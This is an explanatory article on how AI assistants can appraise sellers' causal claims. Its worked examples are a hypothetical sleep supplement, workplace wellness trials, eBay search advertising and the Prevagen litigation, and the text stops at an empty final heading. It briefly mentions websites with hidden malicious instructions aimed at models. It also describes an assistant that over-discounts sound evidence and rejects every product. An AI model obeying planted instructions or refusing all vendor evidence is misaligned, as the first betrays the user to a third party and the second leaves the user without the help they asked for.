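# Training AI agents to appraise causal claims in vendor and advertising evidence

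## Causal claims in sales material and what it means to discount them

A causal claim is a claim that using a product changes an outcome compared with what would have happened without it. Sellers often make such claims, sometimes outright ("cuts heating bills by 20%") and sometimes by putting a product next to a good result and leaving the buyer to connect them. Vendor evidence is the studies, statistics, testimonials and comparisons that a seller produces, pays for or selects to support a product. Buyers have always had to decide how far to believe this evidence, and many now hand part of that decision to an AI assistant. An AI assistant is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that gathers information and chooses or recommends on a user's behalf. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI began offering developers healthcare configurations of its models that can search an index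 of medical evidence and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An assistant that finds evidence also has to appraise it. Experiments can test how well language models do this and whether training can improve them.

Suppose a company sells sleep supplement capsules, and the only evidence on its web page is that people who buy them sleep 40 minutes a night longer than people who don't. Suppose also that the figure is accurate. The company surveyed several thousand adults and calculated correctly that buyers averaged 7 hours 10 minutes and non-buyers 6 hours 30. A user who sleeps badly asks an assistant whether to buy the capsules. What would the company have to show before the assistant could say that the capsules will help?

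### The night that didn't happen

The user's question concerns two versions of the same night, one with a capsule and one without. Y(1) is the number of minutes the user would sleep with the capsule, and Y(0) is the number without it. The causal effect of the capsule on this user is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers, because the user either takes the capsule that night or doesn't. Researchers therefore usually estimate an average effect over many people instead, by comparing people who took the capsule with people who did not.

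The trouble is that the comparison group has to stand in for the missing nights. The company's survey sets the sleep of buyers with capsules against the sleep of non-buyers without them. That gap splits into two parts:

observed gap = effect of the capsules on buyers + difference that would exist anyway

The "difference that would exist anyway" is how much longer buyers would sleep than non-buyers if the company had never sold a capsule. The 40 minutes might be a 5-minute effect plus a 35-minute difference between the two kinds of people, or it might all be effect. The effect might even be 60 minutes, offset by a 20-minute difference in the other direction, since people who buy sleep aids may well be worse sleepers to begin with. The survey fits all three possibilities equally well, and so would a larger one.

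A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning people to treatment or comparison by chance. Suppose a researcher draws lots to give 200 people the capsule and 200 an identical dummy. The draw is unrelated to income, bedtime, coffee habits or anything the researcher didn't think to ask about. The groups therefore differ only by chance at the start, and statisticians can calculate how large chance differences tend to be. If the standard deviation of sleep across people is 60 minutes, the gap between the two group averages has a standard error of 60 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 6 minutes. If the capsule had no effect, the gap would be less than 12 minutes in either direction in about 95 of 100 such trials, and a gap of 40 minutes would be very unlikely.

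Randomized trials can mislead. Participants may drop out or stop taking the capsules, and results from healthy students may not apply to a sixty-year-old night nurse. A comparison without random assignment can still have some value, because researchers can match buyers with similar non-buyers or adjust for the differences they have measured. But they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure, and people who buy the sleep capsules could differ from those who don't in many such ways.

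### How an accurate figure misleads

Confounding occurs when the compared groups differ in something besides the product that also affects the outcome. Buyers of a sleep supplement have money to spare, and may be less likely to work nights or have a newborn at home. Some have just decided to improve their sleep, and gave up late coffee the same week they ordered the capsules. Any of these differences could help them sleep longer, but the company credits all of the extra sleep in its survey to the product.

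Even if the company runs proper trials, it may cherry-pick by reporting only the favourable trials, subgroups or outcomes. The capsules may have done nothing for the participants as a whole, for example, and the 40 minutes may come from women over fifty at weekends. The usual safeguard is a primary outcome, the one result that a trial names in advance as its main test. A reader who knows the primary outcome can notice when the advertisement features a different one.

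The capsules might also do well on the wrong measure. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood value, used in place of the outcome people care about. If the "sleep" in the advertisement came from a wristband that counts lying still as sleeping, the capsules could add 40 minutes of stillness and leave the user as tired as before, or groggier. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the trial would correctly estimate the capsules' effect on wristband readings, not on how rested the user feels.

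### Putting a number on the doubt

To discount evidence is to give it less weight than its face value because of how it was produced or selected. The Bayes factor measures that weight as how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and one of exactly 1 should change nobody's mind.

Suppose a product has a 0.2 probability of working before any evidence comes in. A trial will detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the trial comes out positive, the Bayes factor is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The starting odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 16 gives 16 to 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

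The same calculation is easier to follow with a hundred products. Twenty of them work, and trials detect sixteen of those. The other eighty don't work, but trials wrongly pass four. So twenty products have a positive trial, and sixteen of them work.

The cases in the table below have the same product and trial quality as before, and differ only in what the assistant learns and how it came to learn it. In the second and third rows, the company has run five independent trials and advertises a success if it has one. The last row has no trial, only the survey of buyers and non-buyers. The probabilities in that row are guesses, which assume that a gap like the one in the advertisement would appear about half the time even if the capsules were useless.

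| What the assistant learns | Probability if the product works | Probability if it doesn't | Bayes factor | Probability that it works, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only trial was positive | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 |
| At least one of five trials was positive | 0.9997 | 0.226 | 4.4 | 0.52 |
| Exactly one of five trials was positive | 0.0064 | 0.204 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Buyers sleep longer than non-buyers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.23 |

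The company could print the same sentence about the same positive trial in each of the first three cases. If that trial is the only one, the sentence is strong evidence. If the assistant knows that the company had five chances to get a success, the sentence is roughly a quarter as strong, though it still more than doubles the starting probability. If the assistant finds that the other four trials all failed, the five results together are strong evidence against the product. Finding the missing results is therefore better than discounting for selection, when an assistant can do it.

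The table also shows why discounting has to be proportionate. Over-discounting means rejecting or underweighting sound evidence. The extreme case is an assistant that treats everything from a seller as having a Bayes factor of 1. No seller can fool it, but it is useless to its user because it leaves the probability that each product works at 0.2, whatever the evidence shows. Among the hundred products above, it would pass over the sixteen that work and have a trial showing it. Ignoring only the studies that sellers paid for has nearly the same result, since the maker of a product is often the only party with a reason to pay for a trial of it. The seller's interest is a good reason to ask about unreported trials and switched outcomes, but it doesn't show that either occurred.

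If every advertisement used in training or testing is flawed, an assistant that rejects everything gets full marks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two of the leading developers publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, and both have some bearing on sellers' claims. OpenAI issued the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as one reason for the update that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address." Shopping for sleep capsules is one such situation, since the user's instructions concern sleep and price and almost certainly don't mention confounding.

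OpenAI organises its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. A user may ask it to argue one side, but it shouldn't adopt a side because it guesses that the user would like to hear it. So a user who already believes in the capsules should get the same appraisal as a sceptic. An earlier revision, of August 18, 2026, is more directly relevant because it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The question "Since these add 40 minutes of sleep, which size should I get?" contains such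 a premise.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, listed being misled by a third party as one example of misaligned goals and illustrated it with a website containing hidden malicious instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the 2026 version makes third-party manipulation one of three main sources of risk. It is debatable whether the sleep advertisement counts as third-party manipulation, because it contains no hidden instruction and no false figure. A model could refuse every instruction planted in a web page and still accept a confounded comparison at face value.

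In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment." The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise them when appropriate. This seems about right for how hard the assistant should press its doubts about the capsules. It should explain that the 40 minutes come from comparing different kinds of people and hardly raise the chance that the product works, but the user can still have the capsules. The approach is harder to apply when the assistant draws up a shortlist or places the order itself, because its own judgment of the evidence has then decided much of the matter before the user sees anything.

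Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, emphasises character more and rules less. Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec has widened this contrast. Anthropic wants Claude to show "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity in handling real-world decision-making," and may add guidelines on particular matters such as medical advice. Under this approach, Claude would appraise a seller's study with the same good judgement it is meant to use elsewhere.

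Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In March 2026, OpenAI measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the Spec as a whole, so a model could score well and still be a poor judge of advertisements. Mowshowitz also complains that many examples in the 2026 version have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. Vendor evidence contains many such cases, in which a study has a real flaw but also some real value.

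### Spotting, weighing and acting

To handle the sleep advertisement well, an assistant has to notice that buyers differ from non-buyers, judge how much this flaw matters (in the table, the difference between a Bayes factor of 16 and one of 1.2), and change its recommendation accordingly. It may be able to do one of these without the others.

Weaker evidence sometimes shouldn't change the recommendation at all. Suppose a month of capsules costs $25, and the user would pay up to $60 for a month of a supplement that was certain to work. Ignoring side effects, buying makes sense when the probability that the capsules work is above 25/60, or about 0.42. One positive trial with no other trials behind it puts the probability at 0.80. One success picked from five trials puts it at 0.52, so an assistant that learns of the selection and can't get the other results should sound less confident but still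 recommend the capsules. The survey of buyers leaves the probability at 0.23, so the assistant should then recommend against buying. An assistant that rejects a product for any flaw in the evidence gets the five-trial case wrong, even though its criticism of the evidence is correct.

Spotting is the easiest of these abilities to test, since an examiner can hand over a study and ask what is wrong with it. Medicine's risk-of-bias tools suit this kind of test. They are structured forms for judging how likely it is that a study's design, conduct or reporting distorted its result. But asking what is wrong with a study gives the model a strong hint that something is. A user who asks for a good sleep supplement under $30 gives no such hint, and the seller's page, which may be the longest text the model reads, pushes the model toward accepting the seller's claims.

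A model may therefore identify a flaw when asked about it but not let it change a later judgement, which is called the recognition–use gap. A tester can check for this gap by giving an assistant the same shopping request twice, with two versions of the seller's page that match in price, tone and claimed benefit. One version supports the claimed 40 minutes with a sound randomised trial, and the other uses the survey of buyers. Afterwards, the tester asks the assistant to criticise each piece of evidence. If the assistant explains the confounding in the survey but recommended the capsules just as warmly both times, it has the gap. If it rejected the capsules both times, it has over-discounted the trial.

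## Confounded comparisons: workplace wellness programmes and online advertising

The sleep survey is fictional, but employers buy workplace wellness programmes on similar evidence. These programmes offer staff health checks, classes and often small payments for taking part, and their sellers usually promise lower medical bills or less absence. The programmes cover more than 50 million workers in the United States. Most studies of them have compared employees who took part with those who didn't. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports both that comparison and a randomised trial of the same programme, so readers can see how much the two results differ.

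### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

In July 2016 the three economists invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to fill in a health survey, and 4,834 did. They then randomly selected 3,300 of these respondents, who could join a new programme called iThrive. The other 1,534 could not. iThrive began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits. Employees who finished both could go on to classes such as tai chi and weight management. Those who completed everything over two years earned between $50 and $650, depending on a further draw. In the first year 56% of the invited group finished the screening and questionnaire, and they count as participants below.

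A seller would typically compare the 56% who joined with the 44% who had the same offer and didn't. The trial compares everyone who got the offer, whether or not they joined, with everyone who didn't get it. Because only some of the first group joined, that difference understates the effect on each participant, so Jones and colleagues scale it up. For example, a difference of 1.3 percentage points in job exits between the two groups becomes 2.2 points per participant.

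| First-year outcome | Participants minus non-participants | The same, adjusted | Randomised estimate | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Ran in the 2017 local races | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
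| Ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +6.0 points | +5.6 points |
| Thinks management prioritises health | −0.4 points | −0.7 points | +8.7 points | +7.7 points |

A seller who had only the first column could truthfully advertise that participants spent over $1,600 less a year on medical care and were much less likely to quit. In the randomised columns, only the estimates in the last two rows are statistically distinguishable from zero.

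The spending estimates are imprecise. The adjusted participant figure of −$104 falls just outside the 99% confidence interval around the adjusted randomised figure, and that comparison doesn't account for the sampling error in the −$104 itself. Jones and colleagues also hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance. Their findings about the participants in the period before iThrive existed are more convincing.

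In the 13 months before the programme, average spending was $479 a month, and future participants spent $115 a month less than future non-participants. So most of the $137 gap was there before anyone had a screening. Participants were also 8.9 percentage points more likely to have run in the local races during the previous three years, and had visited the gym on about two more days a year. This is self-selection, because people chose whether to join and their reasons for joining also affected their health. Someone who already runs and goes to the gym probably finds a screening less tedious and less worrying.

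Staff with no medical spending tended not to join, but so did those with bills above $2,338 a month, so the participants weren't simply the healthiest staff. The absence of the second group lowered the participants' average spending, because a few very large bills can raise an average a lot. Before the programme, participants had also taken slightly more sick leave than other staff, and fewer of them worked over 50 hours a week. A seller who measured success by working hours might therefore have made the programme look worse than it was, so an assistant can't assume that self-selection always makes a product look better.

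The simple comparison did come close to the trial's result on health screenings, which the programme increased. It did not show the improvement in how staff saw management, perhaps because the offer also improved the views of employees who didn't take it up.

The results didn't improve with time. Thirty months after the draw, the estimated effect of being offered iThrive was about $6 more in medical spending a month (95% confidence interval −$34 to +$45), with extreme bills capped. The difference in job exits had shrunk to 0.2 percentage points.

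Jones and colleagues also compared their results with 112 earlier estimates of the effect on spending and absence, and their confidence intervals excluded 94 of them. Self-selection is unlikely to explain all of these differences, because the intervals excluded 21 of the 22 estimates that came from randomised trials. Publication bias may be part of the explanation. Jones and colleagues calculated that studies without a statistically significant result were about a third as likely to be published as studies showing significant savings.

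### A second trial, at a warehouse retailer

Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker helped create the optimism about wellness programmes. In a widely cited 2010 review with David Cutler, they estimated that each dollar spent on a programme cut medical costs by $3.27 and absence costs by $2.73. They later ran a trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retail chain, reported in *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019). They chose 20 worksites at random to receive a programme and compared them with 140 others, with nearly 33,000 employees across the 160 sites.

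After 18 months, 69.8% of the employees surveyed at the programme sites reported exercising regularly, compared with 61.9% at the comparison sites, and 69.2% reported actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7%. Song and Baicker found no significant effect on the other 27 self-reported outcomes, on ten clinical measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol, on 38 measures of medical spending and use, or on absence, job tenure and job performance. Offering the programme to whole worksites may have changed their culture and so improved habits, as J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, suggests. But fewer than half of the staff took part in the surveys, and people who have heard a lot at work about exercise may also be more willing to say that they exercise.

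SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reported in 2021 on the three-year follow-up, which covered 25 programme sites and 135 others. Employees again reported better habits, but Song and Baicker again found no significant difference in clinical measures, spending or absence. According to MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement*, only about 28% of employees at the programme sites completed at least one module. Averaging over everyone at a site dilutes any effect on those who use the programme. If each user saved $500 a year, the average saving would be only $140 per employee, which would be hard to detect amid the ordinary variation in medical bills.

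Two trials without a significant saving don't prove that the saving is zero. In an interview for Harvard Medical School's *Workplace Wellness*, Song said the 18-month estimate was a saving of $475 per person per year, about 10%, but was not statistically significant. Song added that different managers might read such a result differently. An assistant advising an employer could reasonably report that large, quick savings look unlikely, that small ones remain possible, and that staff seem to like the programmes.

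Weaker studies continue to appear alongside the trials. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* describes a 90-day programme for health workers in the United Arab Emirates whose participants lost weight and became fitter. The study had no comparison group, and its researchers call for randomised trials to confirm the result. *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program* (Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues, 2024) estimates savings among enrolled employees. Six of its seven authors work for UR Medicine Employee Wellness, at the University of Rochester, so the comparison behind the savings deserves a close look.

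### What adjustment removes and what it leaves

The usual answer to self-selection is to adjust for it. A small example shows why this often helps less than one would hope.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Half are in good health, with medical bills averaging $2,000 a year, and half are in poor health, with bills averaging $6,000. The company buys a wellness programme that has no effect, and 80% of the healthy employees and 40% of the unhealthy ones join. The 600 joiners are 400 healthy people and 200 unhealthy ones, and their bills average $3,333. The 400 who don't join are mostly unhealthy and their bills average $5,000, so the programme appears to save $1,667 per person.

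The company's analyst can't see anyone's health but has last year's medical bills, so compares people whose bills were similar. Bills are an imperfect sign of health. Last year 90% of the healthy half had a low bill, but so did 20% of the unhealthy half, because they happened to need little care.

| Employees compared | Joiners' average bill | Non-joiners' average bill | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
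| Everyone | $3,333 | $5,000 | $1,667 |
| Low bill last year | $2,400 | $3,600 | $1,200 |
| High bill last year | $5,200 | $5,840 | $640 |

The adjusted saving averages about $950 across all employees. Adjustment has removed about 40% of the error, and the rest remains because people with the same bills can differ in health. Among people with low bills last year, 90% of the joiners are healthy, compared with only 60% of the non-joiners. If the company had chosen at random who got the offer, both groups would have been about half healthy, with average bills near $4,000, and the comparison would have shown no saving.

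The Illinois results were similar. The adjusted column in the first table draws on prior spending, age, salary, race and a long health survey, with an algorithm choosing the most predictive items. The adjustment reduced the apparent saving only from $137 a month to $104, but it removed about three-fifths of the gap in running.

Prior spending can be more useful for comparing how much each group's average bill changed. In the example, if employees' health is stable, the joiners' average bill was already $1,667 lower last year, so the estimated saving is zero. In Illinois, subtracting the earlier gap of $115 from the later one of $137 leaves an apparent saving of only about $22 a month. But this method relies on the gap staying constant without the programme, and it can mislead when people join just as their spending is about to change. An employee who signs up after an expensive heart scare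 will probably have lower bills the next year even without the programme.

### Paying for customers who were coming anyway

Companies sell advertising with causal claims. An online advertiser can see who clicked on an advertisement and then bought something, but this doesn't show that the advertisement caused the purchase. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014) tested whether advertisements caused purchases at eBay, where all three worked. *Econometrica* published their paper, *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, in 2015.

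In March 2012 eBay stopped paying Yahoo and Microsoft for advertisements on searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes". People who search for that presumably already intend to visit eBay. Blake and colleagues report in a supplement that clicks from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6% afterwards, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of removing the advertisements from seasonal changes in online shopping. eBay was still buying the same kind of advertisement on Google, so the researchers used clicks from Google to estimate what would have happened anyway. They concluded that the free links in the search results captured 99.5% of the clicks that eBay had stopped buying.

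The larger experiment covered advertisements on searches that didn't mention eBay, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul". eBay turned off these advertisements for 60 days in randomly chosen areas with about 30% of its American traffic. Blake and colleagues first calculated the return on advertising as an analyst without an experiment might, by regressing sales on advertising spending. This gave a return above 4,100%, or more than $41 gained for each dollar spent. With controls for time and place, it was still above 1,400%. The estimated return from the experiment was −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%), a short-run loss of about 63 cents for each dollar spent.

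The regressions were so inaccurate because eBay paid by the click. At times and in places where people wanted to shop more, they clicked on more advertisements and also bought more, so spending and sales rose together even if the advertisements persuaded nobody. Controls for time and place removed some of this bias, but they couldn't account for what an individual had already decided to buy.

The advertisements did bring in new users, and they led customers who had bought only one or two items in the previous year to buy more. But most of the cost went on frequent customers, who already knew about eBay. An assistant advising a little-known shop shouldn't apply the −63% figure to it, since most people who see the shop's advertisements will never have heard of it.

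*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether detailed data about individuals, which eBay's regressions lacked, would be enough to recover the results of 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook. It set the randomised results aside and tried to estimate them from over 5,000 facts about each user. One method matched people with similar estimated chances of seeing the advertisement. The other used machine learning to model both who saw it and what they did afterwards.

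Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement raises an outcome. For outcomes early, midway and late on the path to a purchase, the machine-learning method gave median lifts of 83%, 58% and 24%, while matching gave 173%, 176% and 64%. Matching's estimates were two to three times as high for the same campaigns, so at least one method was far off. Gordon and colleagues found large errors in both when they compared them with the experiments, and concluded that they couldn't reliably estimate a campaign's effect without an experiment. Most advertisers have much less data than these researchers had. An assistant should therefore give little weight to a seller's claim that its analysts used machine learning or controlled for thousands of variables.

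### When there is no trial

Sellers can fairly reply that a comparison of customers is often the only evidence available. A software firm with forty clients can't run a useful trial, and few shops would stop advertising in nearly a third of the country for two months to learn whether their advertisements work. Ignoring all evidence except trials would also discount too much, since some carefully designed observational studies in medicine have produced results close to those of trials. An assistant therefore needs to recognise the better comparisons.

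A comparison is more credible if it includes records of both groups over a long period before either had the product. If their costs moved in parallel for two years and separated only when one group bought it, a fixed difference between the groups can't explain the separation. A single earlier figure is less informative because it doesn't show whether the gap was already widening.

It also helps if the comparison group wanted the product but couldn't get it for some unrelated reason, such as being on a waiting list or in a region where the seller launched a year later. These firms are likely to resemble the customers even in ways nobody measured. Firms matched on size and industry may not, because they could have bought the product and chose not to.

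Finally, the seller can check for an effect that the product couldn't have had, a test called a negative control. iThrive began in August 2016, so it couldn't have affected who ran in the local running races from 2014 to 2016. Participants had still run in them more often than non-participants, which shows, without a trial, that comparing the two groups is unsound. Similarly, if clients of a warehouse safety app have fewer injuries and also file their taxes more promptly, good management may explain both. Finding no difference in the control outcome is only moderate evidence in the seller's favour, since the two outcomes may have different causes.

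### Questions for "customers who used X"

Suppose a seller's page states that customers who used its scheduling software cut their overtime costs by 20%. An assistant with access to the page, the web and perhaps the seller's sales staff could ask:

1. Cut them compared with what? The 20% may be relative to other firms, to the customers' own past or to a forecast. If it is relative to their own past, overtime may have fallen everywhere that year.
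2. Who decided which firms got the software? If the firms did, why did they buy it when they did? A firm that buys after a terrible quarter will probably have a better one next.
3. How did the two groups' overtime compare in the years before? A seller who can calculate the 20% can usually calculate this as well.
4. What did the analyst adjust for, and what might drive both the purchase and the result that isn't on the list? A new operations manager, for example, could have bought the software and also cut the overtime.
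5. Does "used" leave out customers who paid and gave up? In Illinois 44% of the staff with an offer never finished the first step. A buyer needs the average over everyone who pays.
6. Do customers also do better on something the software can't affect?
7. Has anyone turned it on or off at random? If not, a user with a dozen branches could draw lots, start with six of them, and compare all twelve after three months.

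## Cherry-picked results: the Prevagen memory supplement

A randomised trial deals with self-selection, but the seller still chooses which results to advertise. Quincy Bioscience, which makes the memory supplement Prevagen, ran a randomised trial and found no significant benefit among the participants as a whole. It then advertised Prevagen as clinically shown to improve memory. In January 2017 the New York Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, sued the company. The case has produced a long public record of what the company did with its data.

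### From the trial to the label

Prevagen's active ingredient is apoaequorin, a synthetic version of a jellyfish protein. Early labels had taglines such as "Jellyfish Fight Aging". In 2012, after its trial, the manufacturer, Quincy, changed the tagline to "Improves Memory". According to the FTC's *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the company told consumers that a "large double blind, placebo-controlled trial" had shown significant improvements in word recall, executive function and short-term memory.

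That trial was the Madison Memory Study, which ran from 2009 to 2011. Quincy Bioscience (2025) describes it in its own appeal brief. The researchers randomly assigned 218 people aged 40 to 91 with memory concerns to take either apoaequorin or a placebo for 90 days. Participants did nine computerised tasks at the start and on days 8, 30, 60 and 90. The apoaequorin group did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any of the nine tasks.

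Quincy's researchers then split the participants into subgroups and ran dozens of further analyses, task by task. Most subgroups showed no significant benefit, but a few did. The company relied mainly on the 100 participants who had scored 0 to 2 on the AD8, an eight-question screening test on which a low score means little or no impairment. In that subgroup, the people taking apoaequorin did significantly better on several tasks than those taking a placebo. Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who testified against the company, said all the available evidence suggested that these analyses were post hoc, meaning the researchers chose them after examining the data. She compared this to picking the winner of a horse race after the race is over.

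One of Quincy's graphs also left out the placebo group. People tend to score higher on computerised tests when they repeat them, so a rising line for Prevagen users alone could be due only to practice.

In 2020 Quincy added a qualification to its labels and advertisements, stating that the claims came from a study of "subgroups of individuals who were cognitively normal or mildly impaired." An assistant that reads the label carefully could notice the word "subgroups", but it couldn't learn from the label how many subgroups there were or that the trial as a whole had failed.

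### Thirty looks at the same data

A p-value below 0.05 means that, if the product did nothing, chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. A single test of a useless product therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across thirty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Thirty is a realistic number, since nine tasks and four subgroups already give 36 tests. About half of the false alarms would favour the placebo and be no use to an advertiser, but the chance of at least one that favours the product is still about 53%.

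Tests on the same people are not independent, however. If randomization happened to put a few unusually quick people in the apoaequorin group, they would raise its scores on several tasks and in every subgroup that included them. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false alarm below 79%, and if all thirty tests were identical, the chance would be only 5%. But the average number of false alarms stays at 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 per trial, so trials that produce any tend to produce several. Three significant results from overlapping subgroups may therefore be hardly better evidence than one.

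The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With thirty tests, a result needs a p-value below about 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, however closely the tests are related. When the tests overlap a lot, the correction is stricter than necessary, and an assistant that always applied it would dismiss some real effects. Wittes testified that Quincy made no correction and would have needed one even if it had planned the subgroups in advance.

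The earlier Bayes calculation (starting probability 0.2, success rates of 80% and 5%) extends to any number of independent tests, assuming the seller advertises if at least one succeeds.

| Tests the seller ran | Chance of at least one success if the product is useless | Bayes factor of "one succeeded" | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.52 |
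| 10 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0.24 |

The buyer of sleep capsules who needed a probability above 0.42 should still buy after one success in an unknown number of tests if that number is at most eight, but not if it could be nine.

An assistant can do better than this with Prevagen because the Madison study's overall result is public. If the study was as sensitive as these imaginary tests, a useless product would fail it 95% of the time and an effective one 20% of the time. The failure then has a Bayes factor of 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, which lowers a probability of 0.2 to 0.05. A favourable subgroup found in thirty looks would barely raise it again. The study may have been less sensitive than that, which would make its failure weaker evidence.

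### Quincy's defence

Quincy replies that it looked at these 100 people because it sells Prevagen to healthy adults whose memory is normal or mildly impaired by ageing, and an AD8 score of 0 to 2 identifies them. It adds that the study's protocol specified a sample of 100, and that a peer-reviewed journal later published the results.

The argument about the target market has some merit, because a trial that mixes mildly forgetful people with more impaired ones could hide a benefit to the first group. The argument about sample size is much weaker, because planning to study 100 people is different from planning to study 218 and then rely on 100 of them.

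A result that is significant in one subgroup but not in the rest also doesn't show that the supplement works better in that subgroup. Suppose a supplement raised scores by 2.0 points among mildly impaired people and by 0.6 points among the others, each with a standard error of 0.9. Only the 2.0-point gain is significant. But the 1.4-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.3, so chance could easily have produced it.

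The best answer would have been a second randomised trial limited to people with low AD8 scores, with its main test fixed in advance. A success would have been strong evidence. Quincy's account of its research includes no such trial, though more than a decade has passed since the first.

Quincy's evidence includes studies in rats and dogs, and open-label studies, in which people knew they were taking Prevagen. In one open-label study, by an independent company, Sunsho Pharmaceuticals, scores rose after 30 days, which practice or expectation could explain. Quincy also points to research on vitamin D, which it added to Prevagen in 2016. But it never tested the new formula, and its own nutrition expert conceded the vitamin D studies didn't show an improvement in the general population.

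### What counts as enough evidence

Under American law, a health claim is misleading if the seller lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for it, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the product is useless. The current version of the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, issued in December 2022, defines such evidence as research that experts in the field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The research must also be good enough and plentiful enough to show that the claim is true when considered with all the other relevant evidence. For health benefits, this generally means randomised trials in humans. An appeals court had already allowed the FTC to require such a trial from a seller of pomegranate juice.

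The FTC advises that post hoc analysis may suggest ideas for further research but "doesn't generally provide reliable evidence to substantiate a claim." One of its hypothetical examples closely resembles the Prevagen case. A company tests a protein shake on 200 people with osteoarthritis for 90 days and finds no significant advantage over the control group. It then searches the data and finds an advantage among the mildest cases. The FTC says the company can't advertise a benefit for mild osteoarthritis and should run another study on such patients. In another example, a brain stimulation device beats the control on one of eight measures of depression, with no correction for multiple comparisons. If the measures were independent, a useless device would have a 34% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

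In *Misguided*, Kelley Drye, the law firm that represents Quincy, objects that this stance ignores how science works, citing penicillin and Viagra. Unexpected observations did lead to both drugs, but researchers then tested each for its new use, as the FTC recommends. Quincy also complains about the rules in force when it advertised. The FTC's 1998 guide for supplement sellers called the standard flexible and set no fixed number or type of studies. The FTC replies that even then the evidence had to be what experts in the field would consider adequate, and that its expert, the psychiatry professor Mary Sano, testified that memory claims need a randomised trial.

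### The verdict and the appeal

The district court first dismissed the lawsuit in September 2017. According to CSPI, a consumer group that supported the agencies on appeal, the court held that the agencies had shown only that post hoc analysis increased the risk of a wrong claim. It may be reasonable to require more than that from someone who wants to prohibit an advertisement, but for a buyer, a higher risk of false positives is enough to make a positive result weaker evidence.

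An appeals court revived the case in 2019, and a jury heard the New York claims in early 2024. The jury found that none of eight statements, such as "Prevagen improves memory" and "Prevagen is clinically shown to improve memory within 90 days", had competent and reliable scientific support, and that all eight had a tendency to deceive. But it judged only two materially misleading, both about reducing memory problems associated with ageing. Quincy describes the other six as acquitted. The FTC rejects that description because the jury found those six unsupported as well.

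On November 18, 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Quincy to stop using all eight statements and any similar ones. Judge Louis Stanton confirmed in his *Order* of December 6 that the ban applied nationwide. He refused to impose monetary penalties, partly because of evidence that the defendants "intended no harm."

Quincy twice failed to have the ban suspended during its appeal, which three judges heard on February 26, 2026. The arguments centred on the reach of a New York fraud statute and the breadth of the nationwide ban, according to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026). Both sides were still waiting for a decision when MedShadow's *The Regulatory Loopholes Behind Prevagen’s Rise* appeared, and by July the consumer group TINA.org had listed no ruling in its case timeline, *Prevagen*. A win for Quincy on the scope of the ban would not strengthen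 the evidence for Prevagen. An assistant should also avoid telling a user that a jury found Prevagen ineffective, since the jury's finding was that the company lacked adequate evidence that it works.

### Trials that never appear

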